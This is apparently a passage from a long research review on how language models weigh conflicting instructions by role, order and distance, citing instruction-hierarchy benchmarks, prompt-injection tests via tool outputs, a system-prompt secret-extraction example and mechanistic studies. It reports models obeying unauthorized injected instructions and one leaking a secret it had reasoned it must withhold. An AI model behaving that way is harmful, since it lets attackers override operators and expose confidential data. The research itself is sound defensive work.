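In a test, GPT-4o scored 77% when the user repeated all the pieces in a final message, and 91% when it received the same pieces in a fresh conversation. Both messages contained everything the model needed, so the earlier exchange must have lowered the score in the first case.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, 2026) repeated the experiment on newer models with 414 of these tasks in math, code, databases and calls to software tools. They also inserted two extra user messages into some conversations. In one version, the messages only clarified a detail. In the other two, the user proposed a change, such as buying two bags instead of four, then accepted it in one and rejected it in the other. The table gives the share of correct final answers across all four task types.

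| Model | One message | Several messages | With clarifications | With an accepted change | With a rejected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93% | 63% | 61% | 60% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95% | 61% | 54% | 62% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 56% | 55% | 50% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 49% | 46% | 44% | 30% |
| All eight models | 92% | 55% | 51% | 50% | 47% |

Scores fell by an average of 40% when the information came in several messages instead of one, almost the same drop as in 2025. But on the database tasks, seven of the eight models scored between 36% and 43% with several messages, although they differ greatly in ability. Something in those tasks or in the simulated conversations may have limited all of them, so the 40% average may overstate how badly new models handle ordinary conversations.

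Chen and colleagues then looked at tasks that a model solved without the proposed change but failed with it. When the user had rejected the change, 60% of the wrong answers contained the proposed value, which was the more recent one. When the user had accepted it, 31% of the wrong answers contained the older, original value. A model that followed the user's decision, which came after the proposal, would have avoided both kinds of error.

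*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) found that recent models handle simple revisions well. GPT-5.5 solved 99% of a set of school math problems when it received each in one message, and 97% when the user revised two details along the way. Its score dropped to 87.5% when the user twice switched to a related task, and to 80.5% when the conversation combined two switches, two revisions and two late details. After a switch, some of the earlier information still applies and some doesn't, so a general preference for early or late text won't give the right answer.

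Training can recover much of the performance that models lose when a task is spread over several messages. *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered 75% to 100% of it by having models learn from their own performance on complete instructions.

### Why repetition and order are separate influences

A model's earlier replies can also set an example that conflicts with an instruction. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) had a user ask for the same kind of answer to every question, such as always replying "USA". They then inserted between one and 50 scripted assistant replies that didn't follow the instruction, such as "EU", and asked a new question. The model had to either follow the instruction or continue the pattern in what looked like its own replies.

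The table shows how often some of the 13 models followed the instruction, averaged over the different numbers of scripted replies. In the fixed-phrase tests, the instruction and the pattern each called for a set phrase. In the other tests, they called for different languages, programming languages, personas or stated preferences.

| Model | Fixed phrases | Varied replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
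| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |
| Hermes-4 70B, without reasoning | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |

The range from 1% to 99% therefore applies only to fixed phrases. Most models resisted the pattern better when replies varied, as they do in ordinary use. Reasoning also helped, raising GPT-5.2's score on varied replies from 57% to 92% and Hermes-4's from 4% to 60%. The content of the instruction mattered too. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of fixed-phrase instructions that agreed with its training, such as saying the earth is round, but only 6% of those that contradicted it, such as saying the earth is flat.

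At first sight, following the pattern looks like a recency effect, because the scripted replies come after the instruction. But each added reply both strengthens the pattern and moves the instruction further back. On the logit scale, we could write the combined effect as

logit P(follows the instruction) = *a* − *rN* − *dD*

where *a* is the pull of the instruction at the start, *N* is the number of contrary replies, *D* is the number of turns since the instruction, and *r* and *d* are the effects of one more of each. In this experiment every added turn contains a contrary reply, so *N* and *D* are always equal. The results can reveal the sum of *r* and *d*, but not how much of it is due to repetition.

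Repetition can also favor the older instruction. Suppose a model has written ten records in camelCase, as the user asked, and the user now wants snake_case. The ten records follow the old instruction, so a model that copies its earlier replies will appear to have a primacy effect. In Camassa and Shiller's experiment, the same copying would look like a recency effect.

Researchers could separate the two influences by keeping the total number of turns fixed and replacing some of the contrary replies with turns to which the instruction doesn't apply, such as a user's thanks and a short acknowledgment. Such neutral turns, which other researchers have inserted between a system instruction and a user instruction, add distance without adding to the pattern. Researchers could then also keep the number of contrary replies fixed and move them closer to the instruction or to the final question, which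 would show whether their position matters independently of their number.

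## When a higher-ranked instruction comes first

Suppose the invoicing company's system message requires camelCase and a customer then asks for snake_case. If the model wrongly writes `invoice_date`, it may be giving the system message too little weight, or it may just be following the latest instruction. Both lead to the same reply because the system message normally comes before lower-ranked messages.

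The two explanations predict different behavior on other inputs. A model that favors the latest instruction would follow the company's rule if the rule came after the customer's message. It would also tend to follow instructions in a web page it reads last. A model that gives the system role too little weight might not do either.

### Four combinations of role and position

Earlier equations used *c* for the effect of an instruction's content and *p* for the effect of coming first. We can add *r* for the effect of being in the system message instead of a user message. To measure all three, researchers would send the operator's instruction in each of the four combinations below, paired each time with the same conflicting user instruction. Each cell gives the log-odds that the model follows the operator.

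| Operator's instruction | Before the user's | After the user's |
|---|---|---|
| In the system message | *c* + *r* + *p* | *c* + *r* − *p* |
| In a user message | *c* + *p* | *c* − *p* |

Most tests of the instruction hierarchy fill only the top left cell. Some researchers also swap the contents, so the system message asks for camelCase in half the trials and snake_case in the other half. Swapping cancels *c* but leaves *r* and *p* added together.

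For example, suppose the contents are balanced and the model follows the system message in 27% of decided replies, which is about −1 on the logit scale. Three very different models would give this result:

| Model | *r* | *p* | System message wins when first | System message wins when last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores roles and favors later text | 0 | −1 | 27% | 73% |
| Ignores order and favors users | −1 | 0 | 27% | 27% |
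| Respects the system role but favors later text even more | 1 | −2 | 27% | 95% |

High scores are ambiguous too, since a strong primacy effect can look like respect for rank.

Some chat formats, such as Qwen 3.5's, reject a late system message, so researchers can't fill the top right cell when using them. Researchers can still fill both cells in the bottom row by sending the operator's text as a user message, but few have done so.

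### Results from 2024 models

*IHEval* has 3,538 examples across nine tasks, including formatting, translation, guarding a password and using tools. Each task has a version in which the instructions conflict and a reference version with a single message and no conflict. The researchers tested 13 models, the newest from 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o fell from 92 without conflict to 70 with it, and Claude 3 Sonnet fell from 86 to 31. Qwen-2 72B, the open model that scored highest with conflict, fell from 88 to 48, while Llama 3.1 70B fell from 92 to 14.

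In the tests that pit a system message against a user, the system message came first, so the effects of rank and order are hard to separate. In *IHEval*'s multi-turn formatting test, the average score over six models was 59.5 when only the user's first message contradicted the system message's rule, and 17.7 when the user's latest message contradicted it as well. The score was 84.2 when the latest message contained the rule to follow. A model that always followed the latest instruction, regardless of rank, would produce the same contrast between 17.7 and 84.2. So would a model that gave users more weight than the system message, because the rule to follow changed both its role and its position between the two tests.

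In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled for content more carefully. They combined 100 simple tasks with six pairs of contradictory constraints, such as replying only in English or only in French. They put one constraint in the system message and its opposite in the user message, and tested both arrangements of each pair, for 1,200 prompts in all. The six models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were already old when the paper appeared at the AAAI conference.

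When the models received only one constraint, they satisfied it 75% to 91% of the time. When constraints conflicted, they followed the system message's constraint in an average of 10% to 46% of replies, depending on the model. Changing the wording but not the order made a large difference. With short prompts, GPT-4o followed the system message 47% of the time, 64% when the message added that the model must always follow the constraint, and 31% when both messages repeated the task.

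Swapping the constraints between the two messages kept a model's general preferences, such as one for English, from being mistaken for obedience to the system message. Those preferences were often strong, and all six models favored lowercase over capitals and replies with more sentences over replies with fewer. But swapping the constraints doesn't change which message comes first, so the low scores could still come from role, position or both. The task's position could also contribute, since in the basic setup the task came in the user message, right before the user's constraint. Geng and colleagues ran a baseline with both constraints in the user message, in both orders, but they averaged the results across the two orders to measure preferences for content.

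The order problem also affects their best-known finding, that social status influences models more than message roles do. To test this, they put both constraints in one user message and attributed them to sources of different status. The table shows how often three models followed the higher-status constraint in replies that satisfied exactly one.

| Higher-status source | Qwen-7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini |
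|---|---|---|---|
| System message, against a user | 14% | 24% | 48% |
| A CEO, against an intern | 54% | 32% | 70% |
| A paper in *Nature*, against a personal blog | 57% | 37% | 73% |
| A majority of experts, against a minority | 66% | 62% | 78% |

For the three social comparisons, Geng and colleagues varied both the order of the constraints and which one had the higher-status source, so a model that ignored status would score about 50%. In the top row, the system message always came first, so a model that ignored roles but favored later text would score well below 50%. Qwen-7B's rise from 14% to 54% could therefore come mostly from removing a recency effect, and only a little from the CEO's status. Taken at face value, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 32% means it followed the intern more often than the CEO.

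The evidence for social influence is stronger where scores are clearly above 50%, as they are for GPT-4o-mini in all three comparisons and for every model in the majority-of-experts comparison. Geng and colleagues report that order had little influence in the social tests. However, those tests had both constraints in one message, and in WhoWins, splitting two instructions between messages considerably changed the effect of order.

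### Newer models, with the higher rank still first

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. In 499 of these, a user's request contradicted the system message. In the other 1,824, a tool's output, such as an email or a product description, contained an instruction the user hadn't authorized. Some of the tool tests ran in simulated coding, shopping and health-support systems, where the model had to choose its own tool calls. The table shows how often selected models kept to the higher-ranked requirement, with each category of requirement counted equally.

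| Model | System message against user | User against tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 93% | 61% |
| GLM 5 | 86% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71% | 34% |
| Qwen3 235B | 60% | 5% |
| Average of all 32 configurations | 85% | 70% |

The best models do far better here than the 2024 models did on *IHEval*, although the tests differ. The higher-ranked instruction still comes first, so a strong primacy effect could produce the same scores. That seems unlikely for the best models, because a general preference for early text would also make them ignore users' corrections. Recent models such as GPT-5.5 handle simple corrections well, but this evidence is indirect because it comes from a different model and different tasks.

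Low scores for resisting instructions in tool output aren't necessarily order effects either. Many of the injected instructions ask for something extra, such as a disclaimer at the end of the reply, which a model can add while still doing everything the user asked. A model that does this has obeyed text with no authority, but it hasn't chosen a later instruction over an earlier one. On average, models resisted the disclaimers only 46% of the time, but resisted instructions to close other customers' support tickets 94% of the time. Both kinds of instruction appear in tool output after the user's request, so what the instruction asks for matters.

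The wording of a system rule also affects how often models follow it. McCauley and colleagues compared 99 requests under a plain system rule and under a version that also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. Average compliance rose from 78% to 93%, and Qwen3 235B's rose from 33% to 71%. Both versions were in the system role and came before the user's request, so a compliance rate from one wording doesn't measure how much weight a model gives the system role in general.

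Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 13 models on conflicting instructions in six languages. In one task, the higher-ranked instruction was to translate a passage and the lower-ranked one was to answer a question about it. To separate following the higher-ranked instruction from skill at the task, they divided each score with a conflict by the score without one. Averaged over all models and language pairs, models kept 45% of their conflict-free score when a user contradicted the system message, 56% when a tool contradicted the system message, and 61% when a tool contradicted the user.

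User messages and tool outputs both come after the system message in an ordinary conversation. If only order mattered, the system message would have lost to both equally often, so the difference between 45% and 56% suggests that these models gave users more weight than tools. The comparison isn't perfect, because user and tool instructions also differ in how they appear in the input.

Moon et al. and McCauley et al. got opposite results on which conflicts are harder. In the multilingual test, models did better at following a user over a tool than at following a system message over a user, while in IH-Benchmark they did worse. The two studies used different models and tasks, and neither varied the order of the instructions, so we can't tell whether position contributed to the difference.

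The language of the instructions also affected compliance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 71% of its performance when the higher-ranked instruction was in English, but only 56% to 60% when it was in any of the other five languages. Compliance was higher in 12 of the 13 models when the conflicting instructions were in different languages, and the average increase across all 13 was 3 points. GPT-5 stayed above 95% for every language, so these effects are much smaller in at least one strong model.

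### Rank written in the text

Another way to remove the confound is to show rank without message roles. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, numbered each instruction and told the model that lower numbers take priority. They assigned the numbers at random and shuffled the instructions, so a high-ranked instruction was as likely to come late as early. Their benchmark, ManyIH, has 853 coding and instruction-following tasks with up to 12 ranks each, and every conflict is within one message. If two conflicting instructions had the same number, the model was to follow the later one, much like the Model Spec's rule of supersession.

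The best of ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 43% of the tasks correctly, and GPT-5.4 completed 40%. By contrast, OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, which Zhang and colleagues cite, reports more than 99% on tests with two ranks, such as protecting the system prompt.

Strict scoring explains some of that gap. A ManyIH task counts as correct only if the model follows every winning instruction, and the coding tasks have about six winning style rules each. GPT-5.4 followed all of them in 68% of coding tasks. If its errors were independent, it would have followed about 94% of the individual rules.

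Conflicts still made the tasks harder. Zhang and colleagues compared coding prompts with six ranks and no conflicts to prompts with 12 ranks and up to 11 conflicts, keeping the number of winning rules the same. Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points, depending on the model. The accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also fell by about 8 points each when higher numbers, instead of lower ones, marked higher rank.

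Shuffling the instructions keeps position from favoring higher-ranked ones on average, but it doesn't measure the effect of position. It also can't show whether models respect the system role, because all the conflicting instructions have the same role. To test this, researchers have to move an operator's instruction between roles and positions.

### The system-message test in WhoWins

*Position, Role or Label?* includes two relevant experiments on 14 open-weight models. In the larger one, the system message came first and gave either the operator's policy or the repository's configuration, both of which the study calls the "operator line". A later instruction from the user, a tool or a memory note conflicted with it. The Qwen 3 models followed the operator line in 6% to 17% of decided replies, the Qwen 3.5 models in 12% to 42%, gpt-oss-20b in 63% and gpt-oss-120b in 76%.

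The conflicts among user, tool and memory lines in the same experiment provide a baseline for how often an early instruction wins when it isn't in the system message.

| Model | Reasoning | Early user, tool or memory line wins | Early operator line wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | off | 21% | 9% |
| Qwen3-14B | off | 11% | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | on | 19% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | on | 25% | 12% |
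| Qwen3.5-122B | off | 33% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | on | 33% | 37% |
| gpt-oss-20b | on | 42% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-120b | on | 49% | 76% |

In Qwen 3, early instructions do badly wherever they come from, and the operator line does even worse than the others, so a weak system role does not fully explain its losses. In Qwen3.5-122B, the operator line does about as well as any other early instruction, so the system message gives it little or no advantage. In gpt-oss-120b, order makes almost no difference among the other sources, but the operator line wins three times out of four. Its advantage over another early line is about 1.2 on the logit scale, some of which may come from the label "Operator policy" instead of the role.

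OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages, which fits this result. The models also differ in chat format and the software that runs them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training. Across all usable replies, gpt-oss-120b's 51% is still well above Qwen3.5-122B's 30% without reasoning and 31% with it.

Reasoning had no consistent effect on how often models followed the operator line. In a separate test with that line first in the system message, turning reasoning on raised the share of responses that followed it in four of the five Qwen 3 sizes, by up to 13 points. It lowered the share in five of the seven Qwen 3.5 sizes, also by up to 13 points, although only two of those declines held in both halves of the scenarios.

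Qwen models can apply an explicit ranking. In another WhoWins experiment, the system message said that lower priority numbers win, and two conflicting user messages each had a number. The lower number came first in half of the trials. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-122B followed the rule in 95% of decided replies, yet it followed an operator line at the start in only 37% of that line's conflicts with later lines. The priority rule was also in the system message, but no later message contradicted it. So the model could use a rule from the system message to rank other instructions, but it often didn't give the system message's own instructions priority over later ones.

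### The same text in a system message and a user message

The separate test mentioned above completes the set of role and position combinations, except for the late system message that Qwen 3.5 rejects. The operator line kept its label in both kinds of message, and the task always came last. For gpt-oss, the developer message replaced the system message.

When the task was to call a tool or write a file and the operator line came first, all 26 model configurations followed the operator line less often when it was in the system message than when it was in a user message. The difference was 6 to 49 points in Qwen 3, 9 to 30 in Qwen 3.5, and 11 to 14 in gpt-oss. The text, the label and the order of the two instructions were the same in both placements, so neither recency nor wording can explain the difference.

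This doesn't necessarily mean that models give system messages less authority than user messages. In the system message, the operator line was next to the tool descriptions, but in a user message it came after them. When the line was next to the descriptions, they could have drawn attention away from it, or the model might have read it as part of them. The researchers note that their test can't separate the effect of placement from the effect of role.

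The formatting tasks offer some support for the idea that tool descriptions cause the drop. Those tasks need no tools of their own, and none of the 26 configurations showed the same drop there. In gpt-oss, putting the line in the developer message even helped by 11 to 14 points.

But the presence of tools can't be the whole explanation, because the tasks on ordering steps and refusing actions also provide tools, and there the developer message raised the operator line's share in gpt-oss by 19 to 26 points. In tool and file tasks, the instructions name a particular tool or a destination for a file, so the model may confuse them more easily with the tool descriptions. Researchers could test this by moving the tool descriptions into a later message while leaving the operator line where it is.

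On average across all task types, the system message still lowered the operator line's share in every Qwen configuration, by 5 to 38 points in Qwen 3 and 5 to 25 in Qwen 3.5. Tool and file tasks make up 480 of the 1,080 scenarios, so they strongly affect these averages.

The gpt-oss models followed the operator line about 88% of the time when it was in a developer message after the conflicting instruction, 12 to 20 points more often than when the developer message came first. They followed the same labeled text only 54% to 63% of the time when it was in a late user message. The developer role therefore has a substantial effect on which instruction these models follow, and recency has some effect too.

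In Qwen 3, moving the system message to the end raised the operator line's share by 20 to 48 points, but the operator line still won most conflicts in only 3 of 10 configurations. In the experiment on message boundaries, where the task also came last, a late instruction from a user or a memory note won 52% to 75% of the time. The Qwen 3 models thus seem to show a strong recency effect while giving the system role little extra weight, or even less weight than other roles. The comparison is loose, though, because the two experiments used different pairs of sources.

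Most of these instructions were single lines, whereas real system messages are usually longer. In the WhoWins experiment with realistic text, which included operator prompts of about 200 words, the share won by an early operator line fell by 15 to 30 points in gpt-oss, while in Qwen it rose in some cases and fell in others. The developer message may therefore have a smaller advantage in actual products than in short tests.

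### Where the process fails

A model can break the hierarchy even if it gives the system message the right rank, for example because it has overlooked the instruction. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, divide failures into three stages:

- Identification: the model's reasoning leaves out or misstates an instruction that it should follow.
- Resolution: the reasoning includes the relevant instructions but picks the wrong one, perhaps because it misjudges their rank or misses the conflict.
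- Realization: the reasoning reaches the right decision, but the reply doesn't carry it out.

An automated evaluator classified failures by comparing each model's written reasoning with its reply. Written reasoning isn't a complete record of how a model reaches an answer, so an instruction missing from it might still have influenced the reply.

To see how distance affects these failures, they took conflicts from *IHEval* and inserted zero, four or eight unrelated exchanges between the system message and the user's conflicting request. The system message still came first and the conflicting request last. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 541 formatting conflicts and 1,860 safety conflicts at each distance.

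Models generally broke the hierarchy more often as the distance grew, especially in the formatting conflicts. When Qwen3.6-35B failed with no exchanges inserted, it mostly identified both formatting instructions and then chose the wrong one. With more exchanges, its reasoning increasingly left out the system message's instruction. A benchmark that reports only the final score would count both as the same failure, even though a better understanding of rank would help only if the model considered the system message's instruction.

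The safety conflicts had a different pattern. Qwen3.6-35B mostly identified the instructions but resolved the conflict incorrectly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mainly in realization. In one example, a system message contained the secret code "noragrets" and an instruction not to reveal it. The user asked for pseudocode describing the system message. The model wrote in its reasoning that the reply must not contain the secret code, but then included it in the pseudocode.

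In a smaller test, the system message told Gemma 4 31B to respond only in English, and the user's last message asked it to rewrite its previous response in French. The model followed the system message 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. But when Kariyappa and Suh asked it whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it was almost always right, even at the longest distance. The model still had access to the English rule but didn't apply it when responding to the request for French.

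Because role and order stayed the same, neither can account for the decline. Distance is the obvious explanation, but the content of the inserted exchanges may also have contributed. They came from a general chat dataset, and many of the assistant's replies probably broke the system message's formatting rule. If the rule required lowercase, for instance, ordinary replies with capital letters would set a contrary example, like the scripted replies in Camassa and Shiller's experiment. The language test is less affected if the inserted replies were in English, since they would have followed its rule. Rewriting the inserted replies in the formatting test to obey the system message would show how much of the decline comes from distance alone.

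## Why position affects a language model

A language model may favor the first or last instruction because of its architecture or because of what it learned in training. The architecture should affect any text in a given position, whichever message contains it. A learned habit can also depend on the markers between messages, so it is a plausible explanation for the large difference between conflicts inside one message and conflicts across two.

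Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the input tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information from other tokens into each token, in proportions that depend on the input. The model predicts the first word of its reply from the information accumulated at the last input position, so an instruction's effect on that word depends on how much of its information reaches that position.

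### Causal masking

Language models usually write from left to right, and in most of them, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. This restriction is called causal masking. If a prompt has a line asking for camelCase above a line asking for snake_case, the model processes the camelCase line with no information about the snake_case line, but its representation of the snake_case line can include information from the camelCase line.

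Over several layers, this asymmetry favors early text. If each of three tokens spreads its attention evenly over itself and any tokens before it, the third is an equal mixture of all three after one layer. The second token is by then half made up of the first, so when the third draws on the second again, it takes in more of the first. The first token's share of the third rises from 33% after one layer to 61% after two and 79% after three.

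Wu, Wang and colleagues proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) that in a simplified transformer with only attention, the first token's share of cumulative attention approaches 100% as layers are added, regardless of the text. They also trained small networks to look up an item's label in a list of eight. Deeper networks favored early positions more strongly with every position encoding tested. The right item was equally likely to be in any position in the training data, so the preference must have come from the architecture.

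If causal masking produces primacy, models without it should show less primacy. Diffusion language models are a good test because they have no causal mask and can fill in blanked-out tokens anywhere in a text. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) gave two of them, LLaDA and Dream, 50 worked examples followed by a question. Only ten of the examples were relevant, and the researchers kept those ten together as a block and varied its position. Accuracy fell steadily as the block moved away from the question, and placing it at the start of the input gave no strong advantage.

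In the same experiments, Piskorz and colleagues calculated how sensitive the answer was to small changes in each example, and found that the earliest examples had extra influence even in the diffusion models. Text can therefore influence a model's output without helping it answer correctly.

### What favors recent text

Attention has no built-in measure of distance, so developers add positional encodings, which give the model each token's position. One method, ALiBi, lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance. Another, RoPE, takes the vectors that attention compares and rotates each by an angle that depends on its position. According to Wu and colleagues, RoPE also weakens attention to distant tokens, but much more gently.

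This decay competes with causal masking. For ALiBi, Wu and colleagues show that after *t* layers, the influence of a token *x* places back is roughly proportional to

C(*t* + *x*, *x*) · exp(−*mx*)

where *m* is the strength of the decay. The first factor, a binomial coefficient, counts the routes by which information can travel that far in *t* layers, and it grows with distance. The second factor shrinks with distance. Influence peaks at about *x* = *t* / (exp(*m*) − 1). With *m* = 0.5, the peak is about 15 tokens back after 10 layers and 31 tokens back after 20. Raising *m* to 1 brings the 10-layer peak forward to about 6 tokens back.

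The attention-only theory predicts that very deep models will respond almost only to the first token, which real models don't do. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) attributes the discrepancy to the residual connection, through which each layer adds attention's output to the token's existing content instead of replacing it. This keeps recent information in place. The table repeats the three-token example with a residual connection that keeps half of each token's content at every layer. Each cell shows what share of the third token's content comes from each of the three tokens.

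| Layers | Attention only | With a residual connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |

After three layers with the residual connection, both ends have more influence than the middle. Herasimchyk and colleagues found similar U-shaped profiles in pretrained models. They estimated the balance between attention and the residual connection for each layer of ten models, including versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They then used this balance to predict how much each position influences the next word. Their predictions were on average 0.09 away from the measured influence, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory. When they strengthened or weakened attention in six of the models, the profile shifted in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

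These findings do not establish whether uneven influence explains uneven performance. There is reason to doubt that it does, because influence and accuracy followed different patterns across positions in the diffusion models.

Piskorz and colleagues' experiments also help to define recency. When they moved the question to other places in the input, the diffusion models did best when the relevant examples were near the question, wherever it was. The models favored text close to the missing answer rather than text at the end of the input. In a chat the reply always comes at the end, so a preference for nearby text looks the same as a preference for the end of the input.

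### What training rewards

Training can produce order effects too, because a model learns to rely on the positions where useful information appeared during training. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) tested this in *Lost in the Middle* by training two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. One task was to reproduce the whole list in any order, which made every position equally useful. The other was to reproduce only the last one to seven words.

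Models trained on the second task, which rewarded recalling late words, recalled those words best. Models trained on the first task recalled nearly every word but tended to start at the beginning of the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the answers used in training. When GPT-2 was trained on both tasks together, it recalled the two ends of the list better than the middle. Llama, also trained on both, still recalled almost every word but began its answers from either end.

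The recency effect matches what the task required. The primacy effect is harder to explain, because the whole-list task gave no position an advantage. Salvatore and colleagues trained two other kinds of model on that task. A recurrent network, which processes one token at a time and keeps a running summary, showed strong primacy. T5, which has a separate encoder that processes the list in both directions, showed none. The researchers conclude that primacy requires both left-to-right processing and a need to recall the whole list. But T5 differs from GPT-2 in more than its direction of processing, so this comparison alone can't identify the cause.

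They also examined attention sinks, a pattern in which the first tokens of an input receive a large share of attention even when they carry little meaning. Disrupting the layers with the strongest sinks removed the primacy effect and impaired recall of whole lists, but did not significantly affect recall of the last few words. Because the researchers disrupted attention throughout those layers, they may have damaged more than the sinks.

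*Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (Morita, 2025) reports a primacy effect in a model without attention. State-space models compress the input into a running state that they update with each token. Morita gave each model a list of 64 to 256 random numbers, then a second series of numbers, and the model had to judge whether each number in the series had been in the list. The state-space model was most accurate for numbers near the start of the list. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, was about equally accurate for all positions.

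A state-space model showed primacy without causal masking or attention sinks, so neither can be necessary for every primacy effect. Left-to-right processing can't be sufficient, since the LSTM has it and showed no primacy. Salvatore and colleagues' recurrent network did show primacy, but it had to produce a list, whereas Morita's models only had to recognize list members. Morita calls the result a puzzle for current theories of machine learning.

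Training can also change a bias that a model already has. The 2026 paper *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* studied search models, which turn each document into a vector and match it with a query. It compared models before and after training on data whose answers were near the beginning, near the end or spread evenly. Before this training, Qwen3-0.6B's document vectors reflected most parts of a text about equally, apart from a spike at the end. Training with early answers made the vectors reflect the opening of a document more, and training with late answers reversed the shift.

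Architecture still limits what a model can learn from its training data. In another of Wu and colleagues' experiments, the answer was always at the first or last position during training. A network with a causal mask but no positional encoding learned to favor only the first position. A network that also had a positional encoding learned to favor both, and did worse on positions in the middle.

### Readouts of which side will win

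All the experiments above concern either recall or how much each position influences the next word. None gave a model two conflicting instructions. A model that recalled both casing instructions perfectly would still have to choose between them, so a theory of recall can at most explain why one gets more weight in that choice.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of contradictory constraints, with one constraint in the system message and the other in the user message. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in 10% of replies, and the most compliant model did so in 96%.

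A language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token in each layer. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, fitted to predict the model's behavior. Using activations at the last token before the reply, a probe predicted which side Llama-3.1-8B would follow with 97% balanced accuracy, a measure on which guessing scores 50%. Much of this was predictable without the activations, since a classifier given only which constraints were in conflict, which side had which, and how each message was phrased reached 80%. The gap was similar in Qwen2.5-7B (95% against 75%) and gpt-oss-20b (93% against 77%).

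Balp-Straffon and colleagues say they expected high probe accuracy, because a model that sometimes follows one side and sometimes the other has to encode the difference somewhere. A probe at the end of the input may detect a choice the model has already made without revealing what led to it. Probes trained on one category of constraint also worked poorly on others, averaging 50% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 56% in gpt-oss-20b. They may therefore detect something like whether the model is about to write JSON, more than a general signal that it will follow the system message.

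To test whether they could change the outcome, the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B by adding a fixed vector to its activations as it wrote. They used four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". The vector was the average of four probes, one per conflict. At the best strength, it raised compliance with the system message from 13% to 53% of coherent replies. When they instead added the direction that best separated the two outcomes, compliance reached only 16%, so a direction that predicts the model's choice well isn't necessarily effective at changing it.

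The 53% may include some false successes. In one example, the system message required the present tense and the steered model wrote in the future tense. The scoring code counted this as compliance because it checked mainly for past-tense verbs. Steering had almost no effect in two of the eight combinations of conflict and direction.

As in most tests of the instruction hierarchy, the system message always came first, so these results don't separate the effect of rank from that of order. Compared with a control that put both constraints in one user message, using the system message raised compliance by 20 points in gpt-oss-20b and 45 in Gemma-4-31B, but lowered it by 29 in Llama-3.1-8B and 15 in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers call the models whose compliance fell "anti-hierarchy".

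Moving a constraint from the user message to the system message also splits one message into two. In WhoWins, the first instruction lost 20 to 61 points when the message was split without a change of role. If Llama-3.1-8B behaves similarly, the split could account for its whole 29-point loss, even if the model gives system messages no less authority than user messages. For the same reason, the 20-point gain in gpt-oss-20b may understate how much the system role helps. A better control would put the two constraints in separate user messages.

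*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) used probes on the same Llama model, with 120,000 prompts that extended Geng and colleagues' tests of system messages and social status. By about the tenth layer, the probes could easily predict the model's eventual choice. Probes for conflicts between system and user messages relied on different activation directions than probes for the three social comparisons, such as a CEO against an intern. Zeng takes this as a sign that the model represents the two kinds of hierarchy differently. However, the social prompts put both constraints in one message, while the system-user prompts split them across two, so layout could also explain the different directions.

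Zeng also measured how attention to each constraint affected the first word of the reply. The two constraints pushed in opposite directions in 26% of the system-user prompts and 16% of the prompts that set a majority against a minority. Among these opposing cases, the system message had the stronger effect in 11% of the system-user prompts, and the majority had the stronger effect in 72% of the majority-minority prompts. These results describe how the model weighs the two sides, but the system message could still be weak because of its position.

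Zeng hoped to strengthen the system message by adding a vector, the average difference in activations between majority-minority prompts and system-user prompts, but this steering was less successful than Balp-Straffon and colleagues'. In a case study, one message asked for fewer than five words and the other for more than 30. Stronger steering shortened the reply whichever message had asked for brevity, and a random vector sometimes did the same. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of the message's role, but the case study is equally consistent with the vector just making replies shorter.

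### Mistaking the start of the input for the system role

A model can also respond to position as if it were rank, because the two go together in ordinary training data. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether models trained to respect the system message use the role markers.

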